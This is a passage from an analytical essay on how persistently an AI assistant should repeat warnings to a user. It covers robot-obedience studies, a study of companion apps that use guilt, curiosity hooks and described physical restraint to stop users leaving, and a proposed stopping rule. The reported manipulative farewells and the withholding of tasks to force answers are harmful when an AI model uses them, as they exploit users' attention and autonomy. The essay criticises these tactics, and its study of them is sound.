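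The tenth is a guess, and the true figure could be close to zero for someone who has only one conversation with an assistant. The effect could also reverse after a useful prompt. If the assistant points out that she has entered her monthly rent as an annual figure, she has a reason to read its next remark more closely. Users who deliberately dismiss prompts should respond especially well to useful ones, since they stopped reading because the prompts weren't worth reading. Those who are habituated or tired may keep typing "yes, fine" for some time after the questions have improved.

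## Whether persistence from a machine differs from persistence from a person

A friend who asked someone about her savings every evening for a month would soon tire of the subject, but an AI assistant could keep asking indefinitely. B. J. Fogg's *Persuasive Technology* (2003), a book on how computers change what people think and do, lists persistence first among the advantages computers have over human persuaders. It also includes persistence among the ethical concerns peculiar to the technology. Some software of that era prompted users to register every time it started, no matter how often they had refused.

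A person who nags gives up part of his evening, puts up with the other person's irritation, and uses up goodwill he may need the next time he wants a favour. Eventually he decides that asking again isn't worth it, even if he still thinks the other person is making a mistake. An assistant gives up no free time, and one more sentence costs the company that runs it almost nothing. Because no such losses make an assistant stop, it needs a rule for when to stop asking.

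A person's persistence is also informative because asking repeatedly takes effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's friend has a serious reason for one in five of the worries he raises with her. He asks a third time in 60% of those cases, but in only 10% of the others because asking again is so unpleasant. His third question then raises the chance that he has a serious reason from 20% to 60%, so she would be wise to listen. If an assistant has a serious reason equally often but asks three times about everything, its third question leaves the chance at 20%. She may still react as she would to the friend, because in her experience people who keep asking usually have a serious reason.

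### Scale, memory and control of the task

A nagging brother-in-law bothers one family, and the relatives he nags probably know other people who disagree with him. An assistant may have the same habit with millions of users. If it asks a million people one unnecessary question that takes ten seconds to answer, together they lose nearly 2,800 hours. It also repeats the same mistakes with everyone. If it overestimates the danger of leaving a job, it will press everyone who asks it for a resignation letter towards staying. But a company that notices the habit can correct it for all users with one update.

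Memory can make an assistant more persistent than a person. When a user is planning a holiday in June, an assistant that keeps notes between conversations can bring up a worry about savings that they discussed in March. Friends do this too, but they forget things, so they eventually stop raising it.

An assistant without notes has the opposite problem. It may ask about savings every evening as if for the first time, because it has no record that she has already heard the question nine times. A company that reviewed its conversations one at a time would find a single polite question in each and see nothing wrong.

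Partial memory may be worse than full memory or none. Suppose the assistant's notes include that a user is resigning with limited savings but omit that her sister is lending her money. The assistant then has a reason to keep raising the risk and no record of why she stopped worrying about it. She should be able to read and correct the notes.

An assistant also controls the work she came for. Fogg's list of ethical concerns includes computers' control of "the interactive possibilities", and holding back a task is an example. If the assistant writes the resignation letter and then asks about savings, she can take the letter and ignore the question. But if it asks first, she has to answer to get her letter, and the burden of the question, *c*, includes the wait. When she needs the letter by five o'clock, even one question may be enough to make her give an empty assurance.

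An assistant can hold back work until a user answers its question, much as a bank clerk can hold back a form, but the clerk has to do it in person, and the customer can ask for a manager. It seems best for an assistant to do any reversible work first and raise its concern afterwards. It has a reason to wait when it needs the answer to do the work, or when the next step can't be undone.

### Why a machine might be easier to refuse

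Repeated prompts from an assistant don't matter much if people find machines easy to refuse, and there are good reasons to think they do. Nagging gets much of its force from the harm that refusing can do to a relationship. If the woman snaps at her sister for asking about money again, she may have to apologize, and her sister may tell their mother. She can tell an assistant to shut up and still get her budget. She can also skip its last paragraph, correct it without embarrassing anyone, close the window at any point or switch to another assistant. Most people also assume that it has no feelings to hurt. On this view, ten questions from an assistant might put less pressure on her than two from her sister, and a stopping rule based on human nagging would be too strict.

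This argument assumes that people treat a machine as a machine. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon questioned that assumption in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), a review of experiments on social responses to computers. In one experiment, people rated a computer that had tutored them. They gave it better ratings when they answered on the same computer than on a different one or on paper, much as people are kinder about a teacher to her face. In another, people did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier than for one that hadn't. Nass and Moon thought people were applying social rules out of habit, without believing that the computer had feelings. If so, knowing that an assistant can't be offended may not make its prompts much easier to ignore.

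The habit may have weakened since then. In 2023, Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and didn't find the effect. She suggested that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop as they get used to it. This supports the view that machines are easy to refuse, but a desktop computer that displays a questionnaire is much less like a person than a chatbot that answers in fluent sentences.

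Some people still give in to machines that appear to have feelings. In an experiment that Aike Horstmann and colleagues published in 2018, a small robot begged some participants not to switch it off. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left it on, whereas everyone whose robot stayed silent switched it off. Briggs and Scheutz studied robots that protest against a user's commands and discussed the ethical pitfalls of influencing people with displays of emotion. An assistant that said it was "really worried" about the woman's savings would be using a mild version of the same technique.

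### Robots that told people to continue

The career-reflection trial compared an agent with a written form, so it can't show whether a human counsellor would have worn people down more. Experiments with robots compare machines with people more directly. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had people rename computer files by hand, a job chosen because it was tedious. Half of them worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the rest under a Nao, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a childlike voice, controlled by a hidden operator. The researchers told everyone three times that they could leave whenever they liked.

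When someone tried to stop, the actor or the robot replied with a series of prods that began with "Please continue. We need more data" and ended with "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended after 80 minutes or, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, once the person had objected five times.

Refusing the robot was easier, but 46% of people still lasted the full 80 minutes when the robot was in charge, compared with 86% when the actor was. In the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), two of the researchers report that people argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some later said they had thought the robot might be broken but had kept renaming files anyway.

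Cormier and colleagues raise the possibility that participants were obeying the researchers rather than the robot, which would make sense in a university laboratory. An assistant also has a company behind it, but few users feel they owe that company their time.

A more recent experiment by Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University in Poland found a smaller gap. According to the university, 63% of people obeyed a robot in a similar task and 75% obeyed a human. But those working under the robot renamed about 37% fewer files. They stayed at the desk but put little effort into the work, a little like a user who types "yes, I've considered everything" to get an AI to write a letter.

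Participants in these studies had no reason to think the files mattered to them, so the prods didn't resemble concern for their welfare. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) tested something closer to such concern. Participants practised finding military vehicles in blurry radar images before a test, with a coach who gave feedback. The first four times a participant asked to move on to the test, the coach urged more practice, however well the person was doing. This is quite like asking someone whether she is really ready. The test didn't exist, and the researchers measured how long people kept practising between their first request to move on and their fifth.

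In the first study, 60 civilians continued for an average of about 21 and a half minutes with a human coach and slightly less than ten with a robot. In a second study of 91 US Air Force cadets, the averages were about 28 minutes with a human and between eight and eleven with three different robots. Although cadets learn to follow orders, they were no more obedient to the robots than the civilians were.

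The coach's body made little difference. A modified robot vacuum cleaner kept people practising as long as the humanoid Nao did, and a coach on a video screen was only slightly less effective than one in the room. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, also found no effect of the robot's body on obedience, and suggested that the robot's perceived authority might matter more. These results make it more plausible that a chatbot with no body could have a similar effect, though none of the experiments tested one.

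Authority may not help an assistant change someone's mind. *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, a University of Toronto paper, describes an experiment in which a robot helped 32 people with simple tasks. The robot persuaded people more when the experimenter gave it less authority. Getting someone to finish a dull job may work differently from getting them to accept a suggestion.

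The robot studies support a middle position, in which a persistent machine is easier to refuse than a persistent person but still hard for many people. They provide less evidence about repetition, because everyone who tried to stop was urged repeatedly, which leaves no way to compare four prods with one. Haring and colleagues also had no group without a coach, so people might have practiced for some of those ten minutes anyway. And giving in meant spending a few more minutes on radar images, which is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a new business.

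Haring and colleagues suggest that designers who don't want people to comply could remind them that a robot has no feelings that a refusal could hurt. With an assistant, it would probably help more to say "You can ignore this question, and I'll write the letter either way." This makes clear that the user needn't answer out of politeness and that the letter doesn't depend on her answer.

### Companion apps that object to goodbyes

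Companion apps are closer to a chat assistant than robots are, because they also work through conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, using a language model to write the user's side. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

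On the five ordinary companion apps, 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In some replies, the companion told the user it was too soon to leave or implied that leaving would hurt it. In others, it ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, choose a farewell message and send it. Jessie sent back either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. A button for ending the conversation appeared, and people could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

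| Jessie's reply | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Said she needed them and begged them not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complained that they were leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Protested that they hadn't given her an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbed them by the arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
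| Said she wanted to tell them one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five replies kept people longer, but enjoyment didn't explain this. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while anger led people to send extra messages without staying longer. Little in people's reports suggested that guilt drove them, perhaps because they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people replied at least once after Jessie's manipulative message. In 75.4% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% the person was polite about it. One even offered to come back after eight that evening, although Jessie had just "grabbed" them. These people could have closed the chat without replying, as many others in the experiment did. Users can therefore refuse a machine easily, as some argue, but they are less likely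 to do so than that argument implies.

These results also show why a company shouldn't judge a prompt by how many messages follow it. Many of the extra messages were people saying no again, so counting them as engagement would make the prompts look more successful when the app kept asking after someone had refused.

The experiment is weaker evidence about well-meant concern. Jessie gave people no reason to stay, and nobody had anything important to lose by staying another minute. Each person received only one scripted objection to their goodbye, so the study didn't measure the effect of repeated objections. It also didn't compare Jessie with a person in the same role.

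One result does carry over, because a considerate assistant might easily begin a warning with the most effective reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." If the woman has her letter and is about to leave, the phrase would keep her there out of curiosity before she knew whether the warning was worth hearing. "Your budget runs out five months before your launch" gives her the reason straight away, so she can decide whether to stay and discuss it.

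### Whose interests a prompt serves

The companies behind the companion apps have an obvious motive for delaying a goodbye, since they make money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases. The motive behind a reflection prompt can be much harder to see. Fogg's earlier paper *Persuasive Computers* (1998) distinguished three sources of a computer's persuasive intent: the people who make it, someone who gives it to another person, and the user who adopts it to change her own behaviour.

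Suppose an assistant asks the woman for the third time whether her savings would last. The question would read the same whatever the reason for it. She may have asked the assistant in March to hold her to a savings goal. The developer may have trained it to warn people about money, out of concern for them or fear of being sued when one of them goes bankrupt. Or her employer may provide the assistant and have instructed it to discourage resignations.

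There is a good argument for treating prompts that serve the user differently from prompts designed to lengthen use. A user no longer needs a helpful prompt once she has understood it, but the company gains from every extra minute of use, so it always has a reason to repeat a prompt that keeps her there. An assistant shouldn't use the second kind at all, since an appeal to stay a bit longer contains nothing she needs to know.

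Prompts that protect the developer from liability are a harder case. "Please consult a financial adviser" may also be good advice, and she may need to see it once. After that, the developer can show that it warned her, and repeating the prompt mostly serves the developer, though a cautious lawyer might still want it in every reply. A permanent notice beside the conversation would be a reasonable compromise, because she wouldn't have to answer it or scroll past it to reach her budget.

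Users can't check a company's motive, and the audit of companion apps doesn't settle it either. Flourish, which had no manipulative replies, is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, which suggests that money matters. But it was the only app of its kind in the audit, and Chai, which carries advertising, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the other five. Users also create many of the characters on some of these apps, and language models learn from a lot of melodramatic fiction, so a character might grab someone by the arm without anyone at the company having planned it.

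A user has more reason to suspect a prompt that appears whenever she tries to leave than one that appears when she is about to take a risk. She also has more reason to suspect a prompt that would fit any user equally well, or one that comes back after she has answered it fully. In their final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the wording was coercive or needy.

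People are better at spotting crude pressure than effective pressure. In the conversations the researchers read, 32.6% of people reacted negatively to being "grabbed", but only 4.1% did when told that Jessie had one more thing to say, the line that kept people longest. Relying on users to detect a bad motive behind a polite question about savings would be unwise.

A company is in a better position to check whether a prompt helps. It could remove the prompt for some users at random and later ask both groups how their decisions turned out. If the users without the prompt reported equally good results and only spent less time in the app, the prompt wasn't helping them, even if the company meant it to.

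## Stopping rules tested on one conversation

A company can test a prompt by removing it for some users, but an assistant in the middle of a conversation has to decide whether to ask a question now. Suppose the woman who is leaving her job first asks for the resignation letter. The assistant writes it, warns her that she will have no salary until the business earns something, and asks how many months she could cover. She then asks for the budget, the website copy and help with the pension form, in that order. Finally, she tells the assistant, which can use her email, to send the letter to her manager.

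Each of the four views gives the assistant a rule for the rest of the evening, but two of the rules need more detail before anyone can apply them. For this test, "warn once" means one warning for each separate risk, and the limit fixed in advance is three prompts per conversation on any subject, unless the user has set her own. Of the other two rules, one lets the assistant return to a concern only after a material change, and the other lets it return more often as the stakes rise.

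### The four rules, turn by turn

If she ignores the warning and goes straight on to the budget, the assistant may check that she saw it. Even the rule that allows one warning permits this, because it closes a subject only after she has acknowledged the warning. The rule about material change is too strict here. Nothing has changed since the warning, so read literally, the rule forbids even "Did you see my question about savings?" Its defenders could reply that a warning she never read is still new to her. That is sensible, but then their rule also depends on acknowledgement.

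If she answered that she had thought about it, and has now reached the website copy with no new figures, the assistant should write the copy without mentioning money under the first two rules. The same is probably true under the stakes rule, since the copy commits her to so little. The limit of three allows the assistant to simply repeat the prompt if it has one left, but gives no reason to do so.

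She pastes in the terms of her pension, which include a penalty for early withdrawal that nobody had mentioned. All four rules can allow the assistant to warn her about the penalty, but the three-prompt limit allows it only if the assistant has prompts left.

The draft that the assistant finished an hour ago committed her to nothing, but sending it could be hard to undo, even though it looks like the smallest of her requests. If she works in Britain, she can't withdraw her notice unless her employer agrees, as an employment tribunal restated in *Tony Nixon v Burslem Snooker Hall Ltd*. According to *How to resign*, guidance from Britain's workplace advice service, Acas, an employer doesn't have to accept a request to withdraw a resignation, but should consider it seriously if the person changed her mind very quickly. Her answer about savings doesn't show that she knows any of this.

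She might also have asked the assistant in March to hold her to saving enough to cover a year's expenses. That goal isn't new information, so the assistant would have no reason to mention it under the rule about material change. Under the stakes rule, the number of reminders would depend on how much harm the assistant expected rather than on her request.

| What happens | Warn once | Material change only | More as stakes rise | Limit of three |
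|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores the warning | Check once | Say nothing, read literally | Check, and make the risk more prominent | May check |
| She acknowledges it and asks for website copy | Say nothing | Say nothing | Probably say nothing | May repeat it |
| The pension terms reveal a penalty | Warn, as a separate risk | Warn | Warn, and check that she understands | Warn, if a prompt is left |
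| She asks the assistant to send the letter | Mention that she may be unable to withdraw it, if that counts as a separate risk | Mention it once, as a new step | Hold the letter until she shows that she understands | Mention it, if a prompt is left |
| She asked in March to be held to a goal | Remind her once | Say nothing, read literally | Depends on the estimated harm | Remind her as she asked |

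The rules disagree less than the arguments between their defenders suggest, but each of them gives a poor answer somewhere in the table.

### When another prompt is worthwhile

None of the rules sets out how much good a prompt has to do. In a simple model, another prompt is worthwhile when

*p* × *G* > *c* + *w* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the prompt leads her to improve her decision for a reason, and *G* is what she gains if it does. The burden of reading and answering is *c*, the chance that she gives in only because she is tired is *w*, and what she loses by giving in is *L*. The earlier sum for the stakes view counted any prevented harm as a success. This one counts a change of mind as a gain only when she makes it for a reason, and as a loss when she makes it just to stop the prompts.

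The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that each further request is less likely to make her think, more tiresome to answer and more likely to wear her down.

| Request | *p* | *c* | *w* | *G* = 100, *L* = 60 | *G* = 1,000, *L* = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | .20 | 1 | .02 | 20 against 2.2: ask | 200 against 13: ask |
| Second | .05 | 2 | .06 | 5 against 5.6: stop | 50 against 38: ask |
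| Third | .01 | 3 | .12 | 1 against 10.2: stop | 10 against 75: stop |

Making the decision ten times as important justifies a second request, but no increase in importance justifies a third. If *G* and *L* are both *k* times as large as in the first case, the second request is worthwhile when 5*k* is greater than 2 + 3.6*k*, which happens once *k* passes about 1.4. The third would need *k* to be greater than 3 + 7.2*k*, which is impossible. A bigger decision makes a good change of mind more valuable and a weary one more harmful in the same proportion. Once the stakes are so high that *c* is negligible, a request is worthwhile only if *p* divided by *w* is greater than *L* divided by *G*, which is 0.6 here.

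Acknowledgement matters more than stakes in this model. The second request has a *p* of .05 partly because some people missed or misread the first. If she has answered the first, *p* might fall to .01, and the second request then fails even in the more serious case, by 10 against 38. Raising the stakes further wouldn't change that, but a new fact could, because it gives her something to think about. If the penalty on her pension raised *p* back to .20, the second request would pass by 200 against 38.

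*L* doesn't always rise with *G*. If giving way only means leaving the pension form until Monday, *L* might be 10 while *G* is still 1,000, and the third request then passes, by 10 against 4.2. This fits the earlier argument that a short delay is easier to justify than a campaign against her plan, but the same request would also pass under the model if it were made to someone who had already explained twice that she understood the risk.

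Researchers have come closer to measuring *c* than the other terms. In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2016) describe an experiment in which a charity emailed about 17,000 past donors and sent some of them a reminder a week later. The reminder increased both donations and unsubscriptions from the mailing list. Using a second experiment, they estimated that each reminder imposed a burden equivalent to $2.35 on a person who didn't give, while the charity gained a net $0.18 per potential donor. The first figure depends on their model of why people unsubscribe, and a charity appeal differs from a question about one's savings. Still, the estimate suggests that a sender who considers only its own gains and expenses will send too many reminders.

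The second experiment, with 43,000 donors, also gives some support to limits that people know about in advance. Donors who were told they would get only one email in the next three months were less likely to unsubscribe than donors who were told to expect about one a month. The announcement did not affect whether they gave.

A similar trade-off appears in research on agents that ask clarifying questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on how well they completed a task and penalized them for using the user's attention, with a larger penalty for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. Across eight language models and four kinds of customer service, a limit of one to three questions cut the attention penalty by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned without a limit. The limit didn't apply to exchanges that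 the service's rules required, such as identity checks.

Those results support small limits on questions that are merely a burden. They don't help with *w*, because another language model played the user, so the questions didn't take up a person's evening. They also suggest that the number of questions alone is too crude a measure of burden. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, the attention charge matched people's judgments of which had taken more effort 75% of the time.

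### If her refusal is a bar

The model treats her right to decide as one more thing to weigh. Many people would object that a right doesn't work that way, and Groll (2012) explains why in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*. He describes Bob, a competent patient who needs a feeding tube to survive, understands the operation and refuses it. His doctor shouldn't operate. On Groll's account, this is because Bob's refusal excludes the tube's benefits from the doctor's decision, much as an order would, rather than outweighing them. Groll calls the refusal "structurally decisive". Suppose the doctor instead weighed Bob's wishes against his health, found that his wishes counted for slightly more, and left him alone. She would be doing what Bob wanted because he wanted it, but she would not be respecting his will, since a slightly greater benefit would have led her to operate.

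An assistant that followed the model would have the same fault. It would stop prompting at 10 against 38, then start again when *L* dropped to 10, though the woman had said nothing different in between.

What the assistant may still do depends on what the woman has refused. Groll notes that respecting Bob's refusal is consistent with thinking that the doctor ought to try to change his mind. So if she refuses to reconsider resigning, the assistant may not withhold the letter or delay the email, but her refusal doesn't by itself rule out mentioning the risk again. "I don't want to discuss my savings any more" is a separate refusal. There is a good case that the assistant should then stop raising the subject, because how she spends her evening is as much her decision as her job is, although this goes further than Groll's example.

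If her refusal bars the assistant from returning to the subject, the rule of one warning hardly changes, but the rule about material change does. A new fact's importance is no longer enough to justify a return, and the assistant has to consider whether her refusal covered that fact. She hadn't heard of a penalty on her pension when she closed the subject of savings, so her refusal probably doesn't cover mentioning it once. If she had asked for no more warnings of any kind about her plan, her refusal would cover it, and the assistant should keep quiet.

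A refusal restricts the stakes rule the most. Once she has refused, a larger *G* can't justify another prompt, though high stakes can still be a reason to want better evidence that she understood what she was refusing. A limit she set herself also rules out further prompts once it is reached. Under a general limit of three, the assistant has no right to use the other two prompts if she closes the subject after the first. The model then applies only to the questions she has left open.

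A drawback of treating refusal as a bar is that it protects only people who are competent and informed, so two users who understand their situations almost equally well could be treated very differently. One would have the final word, while the assistant would only weigh the other's wishes. This is a reason to limit what the assistant can do when it judges that a user doesn't qualify for this protection, so that a misjudgement briefly delays the user's decision rather than taking it away.

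### A combined rule

The table and the model suggest a rule that takes something from each view:

1. State the concern once, clearly.
2. If the user doesn't acknowledge it, check once that she saw it.
3. After that, say nothing more about it unless there is a material change, she is about to take an irreversible step that the conversation hasn't covered, or she asks for more.

If she closes a subject outright, her refusal overrides the first two exceptions as far as it extends.

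An assistant can't measure *p* or *w* during a conversation, so the rule relies on what it can observe. If she hasn't acknowledged a concern, she may not have read it, which keeps *p* fairly high. A material change raises *p* again. An irreversible step justifies a prompt for the same reason, because her earlier answer didn't cover it. High stakes alone don't justify a second request about a concern she has acknowledged, since under the model no level of stakes is enough when *G* and *L* rise together. If she asks to be challenged, the assistant is persisting at her request, and she can tell it to stop.

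Applied to her evening, the rule would produce these prompts:

| Task | What the assistant raises | What allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | She will have no salary until the business earns something | First warning |
| Budget | Her money lasts four months and the launch is in nine | New figures |
| Website copy | Nothing | |
| Pension form | The penalty, and whether she could put the money back | A new fact and an irreversible step, in one prompt |
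| Sending the letter | She may not be able to withdraw it | An irreversible step not yet discussed |

That is four prompts, one more than the fixed limit would allow. Under that limit, the assistant would have used its last prompt on the pension and would send the letter without checking with her. If four prompts seem too many, it would be better to shorten them than to set a maximum. "Your employer may not let you withdraw this. Shall I send it?" takes a few seconds to answer, and if she says yes, the assistant should send the letter.

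The rule also has weaknesses. Somebody has to decide what counts as irreversible, and an assistant that exaggerates stakes could apply the word to ordering business cards. As under the rule of one warning, if the user answers a question about savings with a careless "yes", the assistant can't raise the subject again until the budget or some other fact gives it a reason to.

### Rewordings

The combined rule works only if the assistant, or a program that checks it, can recognize an old concern in new words. One task in *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tests a similar skill, using customer-support conversations in which the agent should escalate a case once the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times, whether in the same words or different ones. A message that adds new information or a new question doesn't count. A program has to determine whether the agent escalated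 exactly when it should have. In this task the customer, not the assistant, repeats the problem, but the comparison between messages is much the same.

A small language model got 56% of these cases right when it received the whole policy at once. Mazza and Levi's method breaks a policy into narrow yes-or-no questions and uses ordinary code for the counting. With this method, the same model got 82% right. A rival method, which could ask the model for intermediate reasoning, reached 86%. The best result was 91%, from a different model answering Mazza and Levi's questions.

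An error rate of one in eleven is acceptable for testing whether an assistant tends to reword its concerns, but too high for a filter that silently deletes sentences, because some of the deleted sentences would be the only warning about a penalty. When the checker's result is uncertain, one option is to block the prompt only if the user has already acknowledged the concern and the step is reversible.

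### Later conversations

Suppose she comes back in June and asks for another copy of the letter. Nothing has changed, so the assistant should print it without comment. It can do that only if it has a record of what she said in March.

Zhang and colleagues tested a useful way to keep such a record. Their agent stored every user reply word for word in a log that the model could add to but not rewrite, and kept its own summary separately. When it reviewed each proposed question against this memory, the attention charge fell by another 13% at the same limit, with little loss in the task score. Reviewing questions without the memory lowered both the task score and the judged value of the questions at the same attention charge. The memory lasted only one session, so the result doesn't show how well it would work over several months, but a word-for-word record would at least keep the woman's remark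 about her sister's loan.

Old answers can also go out of date. She may have spent the savings since March, but the assistant can't infer that from the time elapsed, and reminding her every few months would repeat the evening question, only less often. It seems better to warn her again only when she makes a new decision. If she gives up the business and decides in the autumn to leave her job and travel, her answer about the old plan doesn't cover the new one, so the assistant may warn her once about it.

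### Doubtful capacity

In a harder version of the evening, she comes home furious with her manager after an argument and tells the assistant to send the letter at once.

British employers face a similar problem, and the leading case is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023). Thompsons' *Intention to resign* (2023), a summary by a trade-union law firm, recounts that Mr Omar resigned verbally after an argument with his manager. Anger alone doesn't settle whether such a resignation counts, because the tribunal held that the test is whether a reasonable employer would have thought, in all the circumstances, that he "really intended" to resign and was "in [his] right mind" when he did.

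An employer applies that test after hearing the words, but the assistant can ask first. The combined rule already allows one prompt because sending the letter is irreversible. The assistant might tell her that she may not be able to withdraw it and offer to keep it until the morning. If she wants it sent now and shows no sign of impairment beyond anger, the assistant should send it.

Clear signs that she was confused or drunk would change this, because her acknowledgement would no longer show that she had understood. Groll contrasts Bob with Carl, who needs the same operation but is confused and doesn't grasp its risks. Carl's refusal still matters, though it doesn't bind his doctors as an order would. Forcing treatment on someone who is fighting it can harm him more than the treatment helps, and Groll thinks the refusal can even determine what is best for Carl.

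In the woman's case, this is an argument for pausing without questioning her further. More questions would upset her, and her answers would be poor evidence of what she wants. The assistant should keep the letter, explain why it won't send it tonight and leave the subject alone until morning. She can still get round the pause by emailing her manager herself, and Acas points out that a resignation doesn't have to be in writing.

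In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum divide competence into two rights: a power to alter claims, which people use when they give consent, and a claim against paternalism. If a person can have one without the other, doubts about whether she can authorize an email tonight don't entitle the assistant to manage the rest of her evening. It can still help her with the website copy.

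### How a transcript could show compliance

An instruction like "Don't badger the user" is hard to check. In the career-reflection trial, Nepal and colleagues found that the agent followed only instructions that people could verify from its output, such as a two-sentence limit on replies, and ignored instructions about manner. It didn't always follow verifiable instructions either. One version had to collect at least fifteen responses per session and did so in only 7% of sessions. But a reviewer can see and count failures of that kind.

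To make the combined rule countable, the software could log each prompt with the concern it raises, the part of the rule that allows it, and the words in the conversation that support it. For the prompt about the budget, the entry would point to the turn in which she supplied her figures. A reviewer could then look for:

- a second "first warning" about the same concern;
- a check that she saw something she had already answered;
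- a "new" fact that was already in the conversation when the assistant last raised the concern;
- a second prompt about the same irreversible step;
- a claim that she asked to be challenged, with no such request in her own words;
- any prompt on a subject she had closed.

The reviewer should be a person, or a program separate from the model that wrote the prompts. Even people will disagree about some labels. In the audit, two trained coders agreed well about when the agent had demanded a decision (kappa = .80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but much less about when it had introduced a doubt that the participant hadn't raised (.34). The second figure is lower partly because such doubts were rare, which lowers kappa even when coders agree on nearly every turn. A company should still measure how well its human reviewers agree before it trusts an automatic count.

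An assistant that never raised any concern would pass every check on that list, even if it filled in the pension form without mentioning the penalty. The reviewer therefore also has to list the material changes and irreversible steps in a conversation and count how many the assistant failed to mention.
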